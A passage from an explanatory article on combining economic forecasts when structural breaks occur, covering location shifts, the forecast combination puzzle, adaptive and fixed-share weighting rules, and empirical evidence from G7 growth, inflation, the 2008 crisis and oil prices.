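The derivation assumes that the wage forecaster can already see the higher wages when she makes her forecast. If the shift comes after both forecasts are made, her model includes wages but uses their old value. In the example with a shift of 3, both forecasts are then too low by 3 on average, and combining them doesn't reduce that bias. The import-price model still has an MSFE of 11, while the wage model's rises from 3 to 12. The average has an MSFE of 10.75, narrowly the lowest of the three.

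If a break occurs after the forecasts are made, Hendry and Clements write, averaging "will neither resolve nor exacerbate that problem". The protection in their main result therefore covers the period after a shift has appeared in the data but before forecasters have rebuilt their models. They work with forecasts one period ahead and see no obstacle in principle to extending the algebra to longer horizons, but a longer horizon leaves more time for a break to occur after the forecasts are made.

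An own-equation break causes a similar problem even when forecasters know every input. Hendry and Clements simulated one by raising the target's intercept by 0.8, two periods before the end of the 20-period sample, with a correlation of 0.75 between w and z. The model with z had an MSFE of 1.80, the model with w had 1.19 and the average had 0.84. They count this as a success for combination because the average beat both models, but its MSFE without the break was only 0.29. All three forecasts were too low by about 0.73, and the square of that, 0.53, accounts for nearly all of the increase. Averaging still reduced the errors from omitted variables, but it did not reduce the error from the break.

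They also tried doubling the coefficient on z, again two periods before the end. This created no bias, because z averaged zero, but it made the model with z the better of the two. The MSFEs were 2.08 for that model, 2.47 for the model with w and 1.56 for the average. Averaging can help more when a break in the target's own equation changes a response, and so affects the models differently, than when it moves the target's average level.

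Qian and colleagues report a less favourable result for the simple average when the break is in the target variable's own dynamics. They combined six autoregressions, which forecast a variable from its own past values, with one to six lags. After the break, the simple average did worse than two methods that estimate weights, Bates and Granger's and AFTER, when those methods used only recent forecast errors. Six autoregressions fitted to the same series are much more alike than a wage model and an import-price model, so averaging them probably offers little diversification.

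Variables missing from every model are a third source of shared failure. Hendry and Clements added a variable, q, that affected the target but appeared in neither model. Its correlation with both w and z was one half. When the mean of q rose by 1, the MSFEs were 3.40 for the model with z, 2.65 for the model with w and 2.03 for the average. When it rose by 2, they were 6.11, 5.35 and 4.73. Doubling the shift therefore raised the average's MSFE by about 2.7, as much as it raised each model's.

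If z shifts at the same time as q, the average can do better or worse than the best single model. The model with z responds too strongly to z, and this overreaction may happen to make up for the missing q. With a shift of 1 in both, the average had an MSFE of 1.57, about half that of the better model. With a shift of 2 in q and 1 in z, the average had an MSFE of 3.68, compared with 2.73 for the model with z. Hendry and Clements accept that variables missing from every model could strengthen or weaken the case for combining.

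Whether a break counts as an outside-variable break in practice thus depends on the pool. A shift in wages counts if at least one forecaster uses wages. If nobody does, the shift looks just like a change in the intercept of the target's equation, and averaging offers no protection against it. Hendry and Clements expect outside-variable breaks to be far more frequent than own-equation breaks, because a target usually depends on many variables and has only one equation of its own. Their guess about frequency is reasonable, but it doesn't cover how large each kind of break is, or whether any model in the pool contains the variable that shifts.

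### Why a redundant model may be needed later

One model encompasses another if a forecaster who has the first model's forecast gains nothing from the second's. In Bates and Granger's terms, the best weight on the second forecast is zero. Some econometricians advise forecasters to test for this before pooling, and to drop any model that another encompasses. This makes sense in a stable economy, as Hendry and Clements acknowledge.

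The advice to drop an encompassed forecast can fail after a location shift. The earlier forecaster expects growth to move halfway back to 2% each year, and her rival forecasts that next year's growth will equal this year's. As long as her model is correct and the noise has a variance of 1, her MSFE is 1, her rival's is 1.33 and their average's is 1.08. Her model encompasses his, so a test with enough data would lead her to drop his forecast.

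Then average growth rises to 5%, which raises her MSFE to 3.25 once growth has settled around the new level. Her rival's MSFE is still 1.33, because his forecasts have risen with growth, and the MSFE of their average forecast is 1.65. If she never corrects her model, and ignoring the transition, the average forecast has the lowest MSFE of the three over the whole period as long as the years after the break make up between about 5% and 44% of it.

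Hendry and Clements use the same kind of pair as their counterexample. Models that pull forecasts back towards a fixed long-run relationship can keep missing in the same direction for many periods after an own-equation break, while a simple model of changes recovers. Estimated weights also perform poorly here, because nearly all the weight goes to the model that encompassed its rival in the data from before the break.

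A model can also look redundant because its main variable has hardly moved. If wages had been almost constant for decades, leaving them out of an inflation forecast would have made it almost no less accurate, and the best weight on a wage model would have been close to zero. If average wages then jumped, only the wage model could respond. But its wage coefficient would have been hard to estimate from data in which wages barely moved, so its forecasts after the jump could be badly wrong. Keeping such a model in the pool helps only if its builder can estimate the effect of wages on inflation some other way.

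*Pooling of Forecasts* claims only that nobody can prove in general that encompassed models should be left out. This doesn't mean forecasters should keep every model they can think of. Clements and Hendry warn that if four out of nine candidate variables matter, the bad models in a pool of all possible models will outweigh the good ones. Only one in sixteen of those models includes all four variables. They think choosing models carefully is probably the most important part of pooling. They prefer to pool the main economic models with versions of the same models that adjust quickly after a break, for example by adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast.

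## How to set and update the weights

After choosing her models, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one. The obvious method is to give more weight to models with smaller past errors. This works well with enough data and an economy that never changes. When structural breaks occur, it can undo the insurance that combining forecasts provides, because the model with the best record may just be the one that no break has affected yet.

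The inflation example shows the danger. In normal times the import-price model has an MSFE of 2 and the wage model has an MSFE of 3. After allowing for the noise that both share, the best weights are two thirds on the import-price model and one third on the wage model. Then wages shift by 3. The forecaster refits her weights to the errors from that episode, which puts five sixths of the weight on the wage model. Import prices then shift by 3.

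| Episode | Equal weights | Weights fitted to the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Wages shift by 3 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Import prices shift by 3 | 4 | 8.7 |
| Mean of the two episodes | 4 | 7.2 |

In both episodes, most of the weight is on the model that is about to fail. Over the two episodes, the fitted weights do worse than the import-price model alone, which has a mean MSFE of 6.5. The example is deliberately harsh because the breaks alternate and the forecaster refits at the worst moments. Refitting would have helped if wages had shifted twice in a row.

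### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights often beat fitted weights in practice, which is odd because fitting could have produced equal weights if those were best. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after finding that simple averages were among the best methods they tried for combining forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries.

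Estimation error is the best-studied explanation for why equal weights often beat estimated ones. If a weight differs from the best one by d, the combination's error variance rises by d² times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the second is 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.6, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. Estimating the weight by regression on T past periods adds roughly 0.6/T to the 0.6, so regression needs about 24 periods to do as well as equal weights. If each forecast is of average growth over twenty years, 24 periods take 480 years.

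Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. To measure that gain, Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, looked at forecasts of US output from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968. The forecasters had similar error variances, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated, in most cases strongly. Elliott and Liao drew random sets of correlations with these features, excluding cases where the best weights were negative. In the vast majority of draws, the MSFE was less than 5% higher with the simple average than with the best weights.

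With m forecasts and T past periods, estimating the weights raises the MSFE by a proportion of at least about (m − 1)/T. For seven forecasts and 100 periods this is 6%, which is more than the possible gain in nearly all the draws. With 200 periods, the increase still exceeds the possible gain in 90% of the draws. Elliott and Liao also compared the two methods on 6,648 groups of three real forecasters, and the simple average did better out of sample in about half of the groups.

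Structural breaks are a second explanation for the good record of equal weights. If the best weights change over time, a regression on the whole record estimates something like their average, which may not suit any particular period. Elliott and Liao deliberately exclude such changes by holding the error variances and correlations constant, which makes conditions as favorable as possible for regression. Equal weights can therefore outperform regression weights even without breaks, so their good record is consistent with Hendry and Clements's account of breaks but is weak evidence for it.

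### Where equal weights do badly

Qian and colleagues warn against recommending the simple average for everything. In their simulation with six autoregressions, the dynamics changed after 50 periods and again after 100, and the simple average did worse than methods that used only recent errors. The table shows each method's average squared error relative to that of the simple average, so figures below 1 are improvements.

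| Past errors used for the weights | Regression | Bates-Granger | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Last 40 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Last 20 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

When they use the full history, all three methods forecast less accurately than the simple average, as the forecast combination puzzle suggests. Dropping old errors removes data from before the economy changed but leaves less data for estimating the weights. For regression, the harm from having less data outweighs the benefit. AFTER and the Bates-Granger method, used here without correlations, need less data and beat the simple average once old errors are dropped. The largest gain is only 5%, though, and it may not carry over to pools of less similar models.

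The accuracy of an equally weighted average also depends on which forecasts are in the pool. Qian and colleagues started with two forecasts, each based on one of two useful variables, and added a third that was either irrelevant or redundant. The simple average got worse, while AFTER barely changed. If both variables and the noise have a variance of 1, the average of the two good forecasts has an MSFE of 1.5. Adding a forecast from an irrelevant variable, which in a long sample is close to zero, raises the MSFE to 1.89. Adding an exact copy of one good forecast raises it to 1.56, because that forecast now has two thirds of the weight. A ministry that equally weights nine trend extrapolations and one mechanistic model gives the mechanistic view a weight of 10%, even if it didn't intend to.

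This suggests that many favourable results for equal weights depend on earlier screening. Researchers usually remove bad models before they average, and professional forecasters screen their own. In another simulation, Qian and colleagues ranked 20 models. AFTER beat the simple average by about 5% when they kept the top 80% of models and by less than 1% when they kept only the top 10%. They also suspect publication bias, since people rarely draw attention to the simple average when it does badly.

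One compromise is to choose a subset of the forecasts and average it equally. Elliott and Liao show that, under their restrictions, the best weights take this form in the case where the simple average does worst. They simulated eight forecasts with 100 past periods. When six of the eight nearly duplicated one another and the best choice was to average the other two, the simple average had a mean squared forecast error of 1.73, compared with 1.61 for regression and 1.53 for a search for the best subset. When only one of the eight was worth dropping, the simple average had an error of 1.16, compared with 1.23 for regression and 1.21 for the search. Searching for bad forecasts is worthwhile if there are many of them but reduces accuracy if there are few.

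Qian and colleagues propose treating the simple average as one more candidate. Their method combines the forecasts in three ways, by simple average, AFTER and regression, and then uses AFTER to combine the three results. Over a long record it does nearly as well as the best of the three, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of the record.

### Weights that follow recent errors

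The simplest adaptive scheme uses a rolling window. At each date the forecaster

1. takes each model's last few errors, say ten;
2. averages their squares;
3. sets each weight in proportion to one over that average;
4. drops the oldest error and adds the newest when the next outcome arrives.

In the earlier example, one forecaster expects growth to move halfway back to 2% each year, and her rival forecasts no change. When average growth rises to 5%, her MSFE goes from 1 to 3.25 and his stays at 1.33. Before the break, she gets 57% of the weight. Five years after it, ignoring the transition and random variation, she gets 39% with a ten-year window and 53% with a sixty-year window. The shorter window reacts faster, but its MSFE estimates are much noisier. With normally distributed errors, an MSFE calculated from ten observations has a standard error of about 45% of its true value, compared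 with 18% for sixty.

Discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. The forecaster multiplies each squared error by a factor such as 0.9 for every year of its age, so an error from ten years ago counts about a third as much as a new one. All the past errors together count as much as ten new ones. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) describes several such methods for density forecasts, including one that discounts on several levels so that the weights can adapt at different speeds.

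AFTER multiplies each model's old weight by a number that falls steeply with the model's latest squared error, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Each update starts from the old weights, so past errors never drop out of the calculation.

Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, compared such algorithms in seven sets of simulations. He generated the forecast errors directly, without an economic model, as the sum of a shock common to all forecasters, a bias and an individual error, so he could control exactly when each forecaster got better or worse. The next table gives MSFEs relative to the simple average for 30 forecasters over 240 periods. Methods that estimate error variances use a 24-period window.

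| Method | One change in every forecaster's bias | Three changes in every forecaster's error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bates-Granger, without correlations | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Equal weights on forecasters who usually beat the average | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| AFTER (squared-error version) | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Last period's best forecaster | 1.23 | 3.55 |

Bates-Granger weights stay close to equal, which explains both their small gains and their reliability. AFTER tends to concentrate the weight on a few forecasters, which loses the benefit of averaging. In Zhao's simulations that benefit is unusually large, because the individual errors are independent. If the common shock has a variance of 1 and each individual error a variance of 10, one forecaster has an MSFE of 11 and the average of thirty has 1.33. Elliott and Liao found that real forecasters' errors are much more alike, so AFTER's losses would probably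 be smaller in practice.

Zhao also tracked accuracy around the change in bias. Right after the break, MSFE relative to the simple average rose by more than 30% for an AFTER variant that guards against outliers, and by 4% for Bates-Granger. About 120 periods later, the AFTER variant was still about 10% worse than before the break. Shortening its window helped little, because the old weights carry most of the past information it uses. Zhao recommends resetting the weights to equal from time to time, or after an apparent break.

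He also advises estimating fewer weights. Using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, he sorted forecasters into five groups by past accuracy, averaged within each group and estimated weights only for the groups. Without the grouping, MSFEs were 9.1% higher on average. He thinks the simple average may be the prudent choice if breaks are frequent or data are very scarce.

A forecaster can also move fitted weights part of the way towards equal weights. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses the data to determine how far. With ten models and no negative fitted weights, moving halfway gives every model a weight of at least 5%.

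### Weights that depend on the regime

Rolling and discounted weights treat old errors as less and less relevant. This wastes information if the economy moves back and forth between a few regimes, such as high and low inflation. Elliott and Timmermann (2005), in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching*, instead make the weights depend on a hidden state.

The forecaster uses past data to estimate a set of weights for each state and the chance of moving from one state to another. After every outcome, she revises the probability of each state according to how well its weights would have forecast that outcome. She then adjusts these probabilities for the chance that the state will change before the next period, and uses them to average the sets of weights. If a survey forecast gets a weight of 90% in the first state and 20% in the second, and she thinks the first state has a 70%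 chance of holding next period, the survey gets 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%.

Elliott and Timmermann report good results for a variety of macroeconomic variables from combining survey forecasts with time-series models using regime-switching weights. This method can return to old weights as soon as an old regime returns, but it can't estimate weights for a regime that has never occurred. It also needs more parameters than a rolling window. *The economic and statistical value of forecast combinations under regime switching*, which forecasts returns on US assets, finds that the best combinations either avoid estimating weights or keep estimation to a minimum.

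In *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, Luo, Kang and Luo (2025) give extra weight to models whose forecasts differ from the others'. Their method forecast monthly oil prices, US inflation and US output growth better than equal weights and standard Bayesian averaging did. They hope it can anticipate structural change, which seems optimistic because disagreement between models shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. They also caution that rewarding difference alone can give too much weight to a persistently poor model.

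### When outcomes arrive late or change

Every scheme so far assumes that the forecaster learns the outcome before she sets the next weights. But she must wait five years to learn the final error of a forecast for five years ahead, and statistical agencies keep revising output figures long after they first publish them.

Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, tested a rule for weighting forecasts when outcomes arrive late and are later revised. They combined a forecasting model that they couldn't retrain with two methods for correcting its errors, one fixed and one that kept learning. The rule updated the weights only after a forecast's full horizon had passed. Across 28 pairs of datasets and models, the combination ranged from 0.15% less accurate than the original model to 11.5% more accurate.

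Kim and colleagues then studied official day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, where the issuer publishes a provisional figure and later a settled one. Used alone, a corrector could roughly double the mean squared error in zones where the official forecast was already good. The combination reduced the error in all seven zones when they tested it on the same type of figure it had learned from. When it learned from provisional figures and they tested it on settled ones, it reduced the error in only four. Learning from settled figures restored the improvement in all seven, even with a 30-day delay.

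The failure arose because both correctors had learned the same bias from the provisional data, and averaging can't remove a shared bias. Waiting for better data was worthwhile here because the delay was only 30 days. Kim and colleagues also found that the models must not change much during the delay, or the weights will reflect the accuracy of earlier versions. Both conditions are hard to meet when the delay lasts decades.

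### A guarantee for density forecasts

Bayes' rule is a simple way to update the weights on density forecasts, and it comes with a guarantee. The pool is a linear mixture, so its density is the weighted average of the models' densities. After each outcome, the rule multiplies each model's weight by the density that model gave the outcome and divides by the density the pool gave it. A model gains weight if it gave the outcome a higher density than the pool did.

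Take any one model in the pool. In a given year, let f be the density it gave to the outcome, p the density the pool gave, w its weight before the outcome and w′ its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule is

w′ = w × f / p

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln p = ln f + ln w − ln w′

The left side is the pool's log score for the year, and ln f is the model's. Now add up all the years. Each year's w′ is the next year's w, so all the weights in between cancel:

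pool's total log score = model's total log score + ln(initial weight) − ln(final weight)

The final weight can't exceed one, so the last term never lowers the pool's score. The pool's total log score is therefore at most ln(1/initial weight) below the model's.

If the trend model starts with a weight of 0.9 and the mechanistic model with 0.1, the bounds are 0.105 and 2.303. This means that the pool's density for the whole record is at least 90% of the trend model's and at least 10% of the mechanistic model's. Both bounds hold for any number of years and any sequence of outcomes. The proof does not assume that either model is right or that the economy is stable. Kim and colleagues use a related guarantee and also note that a larger initial weight on a model tightens the bound relative to that model.

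Updating the weights keeps the loss small. If they stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, and the trend model gave almost no probability to what happened, the pool would trail the mechanistic model by 2.303 every year. With Bayes' rule, the pool can trail it by at most 2.303 in total.

The guarantee covers adaptation in Yang's sense. With K models and equal initial weights, the bound is ln(K), or ln(K)/T per period, which has the same form as the extra loss from adaptation under squared error. The guarantee doesn't extend to matching the best mixture. Bayesian weights typically end up on a single model, even if a lasting mixture of two incomplete models would score higher. If every model is bad, the pool can be bad too.

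A mixture may also spread too much probability over extreme outcomes. Wu and Griffin explain that this generally happens when the pooled forecasts differ and each gives reliable probabilities. They correct for it by adjusting the pooled distribution after setting the weights.

### Fixed share and weight floors

The guarantee compares the pool with a single model over the whole record. A forecaster worried about breaks would rather have the pool do nearly as well as the trend model before the break and as the mechanistic model after it. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule alone can do very badly by that standard.

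Suppose annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that average is 2% in one model and 5% in the other. If 2% is right, each year of data lowers the log odds of the 5% model (the logarithm of its weight divided by the other model's) by 1.125 on average. After 50 years, a weight that began at 0.1 is about e⁻⁵⁸, effectively zero. If average growth then rises to 5%, the pool's total log score from that date on could trail the 5% model's by 58. Wu and Griffin criticise Bayesian averaging for this slow adaptation. AFTER has the same problem, because it updates weights by Bayes' rule with a normal distribution around each forecast.

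Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, offered a remedy now known as the fixed-share rule. It adds one step to the usual update. After applying Bayes' rule, every model gives up a fixed share α of its weight, and the other models divide it equally. With two models, if Bayes' rule gives a weight of v, the new weight is

(1 − α)v + α(1 − v)

Setting α at 5% keeps every model's weight at or above 5%. A model whose Bayesian weight has fallen to zero goes back to 5%, and a model with all the weight drops to 95%. This setting amounts to assuming a 5% chance each year that the other model will become the better one.

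The earlier proof extends to this rule with one change. In a year when the better model stays the same, it keeps at least 95% of its weight after sharing, which adds at most ln(1/0.95) = 0.051 to the pool's shortfall against the better model. In a year when the better model changes, the new one receives at least 5% of the old one's weight, which adds at most ln(1/0.05) = 3.0. Over 50 years without a break, starting from a weight of 0.9 on the right model, the pool trails that model by at most about 2.6, compared with 0.105 under plain Bayesian updating. If a break comes after those 50 years, the floor limits the shortfall added by the switch to about 3.0 instead of 58, and each later year adds at most 0.051.

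The floor works like insurance. It adds up to 0.051 a year to the forecaster's loss but protects against a loss of more than 50. This is worthwhile if a break of that size has a reasonable chance of happening, but the floor has no benefit if the second model will never be right.

Choosing α is a matter of judgement. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* gives a method for tuning it from the data and shows that the extra loss is the same as for estimating the probability that a biased coin lands heads. α is easy to estimate from data with hundreds of switches, but hard to estimate for a break that might happen once a century, because the data may not contain one.

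Other algorithms impose the floor directly. One that Zhao tested, by Alessio Sancetta, raises any weight below a minimum to that minimum and scales down the rest. Zhao set the minimum at half an equal share, which is 10% with five forecasters and 1.7% with thirty. After the change in forecasters' biases, two versions of this algorithm lost 9% and 13% in accuracy relative to the simple average, far less than the AFTER variant did, and both recovered fully by the end of the simulation.

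### How long the weights take to adjust

A floor keeps the second model in the pool, but the forecaster still has to wait for evidence before that model gets much weight. A simple example shows roughly how long. Annual growth again varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 points. The first model predicts average growth of 2%, and the second correctly predicts average growth after the break. The second model starts with a weight of 5%, which is the floor.

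To reach even weights, the log odds must rise by ln(0.95/0.05) = ln(19), or about 2.9. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, each year of growth at the new level raises them on average by the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which here is shift²/8. The waiting time is then roughly

ln(19) / (shift²/8)

The last column of the table drops the floor and assumes 50 years without a break, starting from a weight of 0.1 on the second model.

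| Average growth moves from 2% to | Average rise in log odds per year | Years to even weights, 5% floor | Years to even weights, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.125 | about 24 | about 68 |
| 5% | 1.125 | about 2.6 | about 52 |
| 8% | 4.5 | one observation | about 50 |
| 15% | 21.1 | one observation | about 50 |

The waiting time is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift three times as large takes a ninth of the time to detect. A jump to 15% growth would be obvious from a single year's figure, but a move from 2% to 3% could go unrecognised for a generation, even though it would make the economy about a quarter larger than otherwise after 24 years. Without a floor on the weights, the wait is at least as long as the quiet period before the break, because the new evidence must first offset all the old evidence.

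These waits are averages, and chance affects them greatly when the shift is small. For a shift of 1 point, random variation over 24 years typically moves the log odds by about 2.4, nearly as much as the 2.9 required, so the actual wait could easily be half or twice as long. Real growth also persists from one year to the next, so each year is less informative and the wait is longer.

The fixed-share rule reacts faster than a plain floor when the shift is small, because it moves some weight towards an even split every year regardless of the evidence. With α at 5% and a difference of 1 point between the models, the second model's weight would settle at about 28% before the break, ignoring random variation, and would reach 50% about six years after the break. The drawback is that the forecaster keeps more weight on the wrong model in quiet times, though this adds little error when the two models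 are so close. For a shift of 3 points, the second model's weight reaches 50% in two to three years under both rules.

These times all assume that one of the models has the new average right. Suppose instead that the ministry's models have averages of 2% and 8%, both with a standard deviation of 2, and growth moves to 5%. Each model is then off by 3 percentage points, so on average the data favour neither. The weights can drift for years with chance variation in growth, and a mechanistic model that started at the floor may stay near it even though growth has more than doubled.

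## How combined forecasts performed through real breaks

Averaging helps most when different models fail at different times. Economists test how often that happens by running many models on past data. They give each model only the figures from before its forecast date, then compare the forecast with what happened.

### Seven countries, 1959–99

The forecast combination puzzle got its name from *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004), which used data on seven developed countries from 1959 to 1999. Stock and Watson forecast growth separately from each of up to 73 predictors per country. On average these forecasts did worse than an autoregression fitted to past growth, and their accuracy varied a lot over time and between countries. Combinations of them often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the simple average,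 were those whose weights responded least to recent accuracy.

A sister study has more detail on how the single predictors failed. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, used up to 43 variables for each of the same countries, mostly asset prices such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. They forecast output and inflation two, four and eight quarters ahead, and compared each model's MSFE with the autoregression's, first over 1971–84 and then over 1985–99. (They used revised output figures, which forecasters at the time didn't have.)

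In forecasts four quarters ahead, 33% of the output models beat the autoregression in the first period and 36% in the second, but only 13% did so in both, close to the 12% expected by chance. Of the output models that had succeeded by 1984, about 39% succeeded again, hardly more than the 36% success rate of the whole set. For US inflation, only about 13% of the models that had succeeded in the first period did so again in the second, against 17% of all the models. In significance tests on past data, 44% of the output equations showed predictive content, but the models that passed were no more likely to beat the autoregression in both periods.

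The term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, forecast US output growth well until the mid-1980s and poorly afterwards. A narrow or negative spread can warn of a recession because short-term rates rise relative to long-term ones when a central bank tightens policy, and the economy later slows. One of the studies that Stock and Watson review found that the short-term rate alone did better in the 1990s. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, add that credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, later became more useful, especially in the 2008 crisis.

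Some turnover of this kind would happen by luck in a stable economy. Stock and Watson simulated 5,000 pairs of a target and a predictor whose relationship never changed, and measured how much each model's relative MSFE changed from the first period to the second. The middle half of these changes spanned 0.12 in the simulations and 0.34 in the real data, so luck explains only part of the turnover. They also tested for structural breaks and rejected constant coefficients in 66% of the output equations and 77% of the inflation equations.

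They then pooled the forecasts with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and the lowest and averages the rest. The table gives the MSFE of the pooled four-quarter-ahead forecasts, with all predictors included, relative to the autoregression's. Figures below 1 mean the pool was more accurate. The output data for France start too late for the first period.

| Country | Output growth, 1971–84 | Output growth, 1985–99 | Consumer price inflation, 1971–84 | Consumer price inflation, 1985–99 |
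|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| France | – | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Germany | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Italy | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Japan | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| United Kingdom | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| United States | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Only about a third of the single models beat the autoregression in either period, but the pool beat it in 9 of 13 cases for output and all 14 for consumer prices. Over all three horizons, the pool beat it in 32 of 39 cases for output and 41 of 42 for consumer prices, and did at most 4% worse in the rest. The gains were also fairly modest, because an MSFE ratio of 0.82 means that the typical error was only about 9% smaller. For US output the gain disappeared after 1985, though a forecaster who kept using the pool lost almost no accuracy.

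Some of these results depended heavily on which models were pooled. For eight-quarter-ahead forecasts of Japanese GDP deflator inflation in 1971–84, a pool of models based only on economic activity had an MSFE 30% above the autoregression's, while the pool of all predictors had an MSFE 5% below it. When Stock and Watson added the term spread to every output model, pooling produced smaller and less reliable gains, because the term spread's failures affected all the models at once. All these models forecast US output growth poorly after 1985.

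They conclude that the instability differs enough from one predictor to another for the pool to "average out" much of it, which is close to what Hendry and Clements proposed. But Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that a break in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Pooling's good record in these countries is therefore compatible with location shifts in omitted variables, but doesn't establish that those shifts caused it.

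The results also don't show when the forecast errors were smaller. Each test period lasts about fifteen years, and the first includes both calm quarters and two oil shocks. A lower MSFE over the whole period could come from smaller errors during the shocks, in the years afterwards, or in the calm years.

### The 2008 financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2008 allows a sharper test, because economists know roughly when the economy changed and can compare a model that allowed for such a change with one that didn't. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016) made this comparison in *Dynamic prediction pools*, using density forecasts of US output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011. Both models derive the path of the economy from assumptions about how households, firms and the central bank behave, but only one includes financial frictions, which allow trouble in lending to hold back investment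 and output.

They let the weights on the two models vary over time because, as they wrote on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, a model that works well in some periods may not work well in others. The frictions model forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones. A forecaster who judged the two models on calm years might well have dropped the frictions model just before it was needed.

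The working paper *Dynamic Prediction Pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2014) reports that the pool's weights adjusted promptly to the changing environment. The pool forecast better in real time than combinations that used equal weights, fixed weights chosen to fit the past, or Bayesian averaging.

This seems to contradict Stock and Watson's 2004 finding that the best weights hardly respond to recent performance, but differences between the two tests could explain the discrepancy. Del Negro and colleagues had only one weight to estimate, and an economic reason to expect the frictions model to do well for as long as the distress lasted. Stock and Watson had dozens of predictors whose success in one period was almost no guide to their success in the next, so weights based on recent performance would mostly reflect noise.

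Weights that respond to performance can adjust only after an outcome is known, so in the first quarter of a crisis the pool depends on whatever weight the better model already has. Suppose calm years have reduced the weight on a frictions model to 20%, and that in each quarter of the crisis this model gives the outcome ten times the probability density its rival does, with the rival's density set at 1. The next table shows the weight updated by Bayes' rule, which is simpler than the method Del Negro and colleagues used.

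| Quarter of the crisis | Updated weight on the frictions model | Density of the updated pool | Density of an equally weighted pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Second | 71% | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Third | 96% | 9.7 | 5.5 |

In the first quarter the updated pool does nearly three times as well as the rival alone, but only half as well as an equally weighted pool. The updated pool does better than the equally weighted one in the second quarter, and by the third its total log score is higher too. In this example pooling helps when the break occurs because the frictions model was still in the pool, and adjusting the weights helps only afterwards.

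Longer horizons delay the adjustment further. The US recession began in December 2007, and the first estimate of output in the last quarter of 2008 came out at the end of January 2009. A pool with weights based on year-ahead errors could have used that estimate in forecasts for early 2010, months after the recession ended in June 2009.

This test probably makes pooling look better than it would have been in practice, for two reasons. Del Negro and colleagues used the data available at each date, but they chose their models years after the crisis, when everyone knew that finance had mattered. A forecaster in 2006 would have had to include a model with financial frictions without knowing that. The 2008 crisis was also the only one of its scale between 1992 and 2011, so much of the advantage of changing the weights over time may come from that episode.

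The forecasts published in those years are less encouraging. Rossi compares forecasts of US output growth three quarters ahead from the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey figure summarises many forecasters' answers, so it is already a kind of combined forecast. Both sets of forecasts were roughly accurate from 2003 to 2007 but badly underestimated the fall in output that followed.

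Both the survey and the Fed underestimated the depth of the recession and then overestimated the recovery. The survey's error was larger in the recession, and the Fed's was larger in the recovery. Because both erred in the same direction each time, their average would have been more accurate than the worse forecast in each phase but less accurate than the better one.

Research that Rossi reviews found that some predictors would have been useful during the crisis, but they were different from the ones that worked in normal years. This fits the argument for keeping a model that currently looks redundant. That advice is hard to follow, though, because a forecaster has many such models and can't tell which of them will be useful in the next crisis.

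### Inflation and oil prices

Forecasters have erred in the same direction for longer on inflation than on output. Rossi shows that both the Fed and the survey underestimated US inflation between 1970 and 1980, while oil prices kept rising unpredictably, and then overestimated it for two decades. These forecasts were for only two quarters ahead, so the forecasters learned of their errors within months, yet they kept erring in the same direction for years. Forecasts show this pattern after a location shift when all forecasters adapt to it slowly.

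Giacomini and Rossi report that the Fed's inflation forecasts were more accurate than the survey's for most of the 1970s and 1980s, but that the survey caught up in the 1990s and 2000s and eventually overtook the Fed. Averaging the two would have spared a user from guessing when the lead would change, but it would not have reduced the bias they shared.

Pooling also lowered the mean squared error of consumer price forecasts in all seven countries in 1971–84, including by 16% in the United States. That 16% is measured against an autoregression, which was itself exposed to the oil shocks, so the pooled forecasts could still have been badly wrong about inflation.

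None of these tests covers the pandemic or the inflation of 2021–23. Stock and Watson's data end in 1999, and Del Negro and colleagues' data end in 2011. Luo and colleagues tested their diversity-based weights on US inflation and growth figures from a study published in 2013. The closest evidence on the recent breaks concerns oil prices, which feed into many inflation forecasts.

Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026), in *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, note that combining models has improved oil price forecasts on average but can work poorly when prices move unusually far. Neither futures markets nor econometric models predicted the price collapse of 2014–16, the negative price of April 2020 or the spike after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Averaging the models' forecasts could not have produced a negative price if none of the models predicted one.

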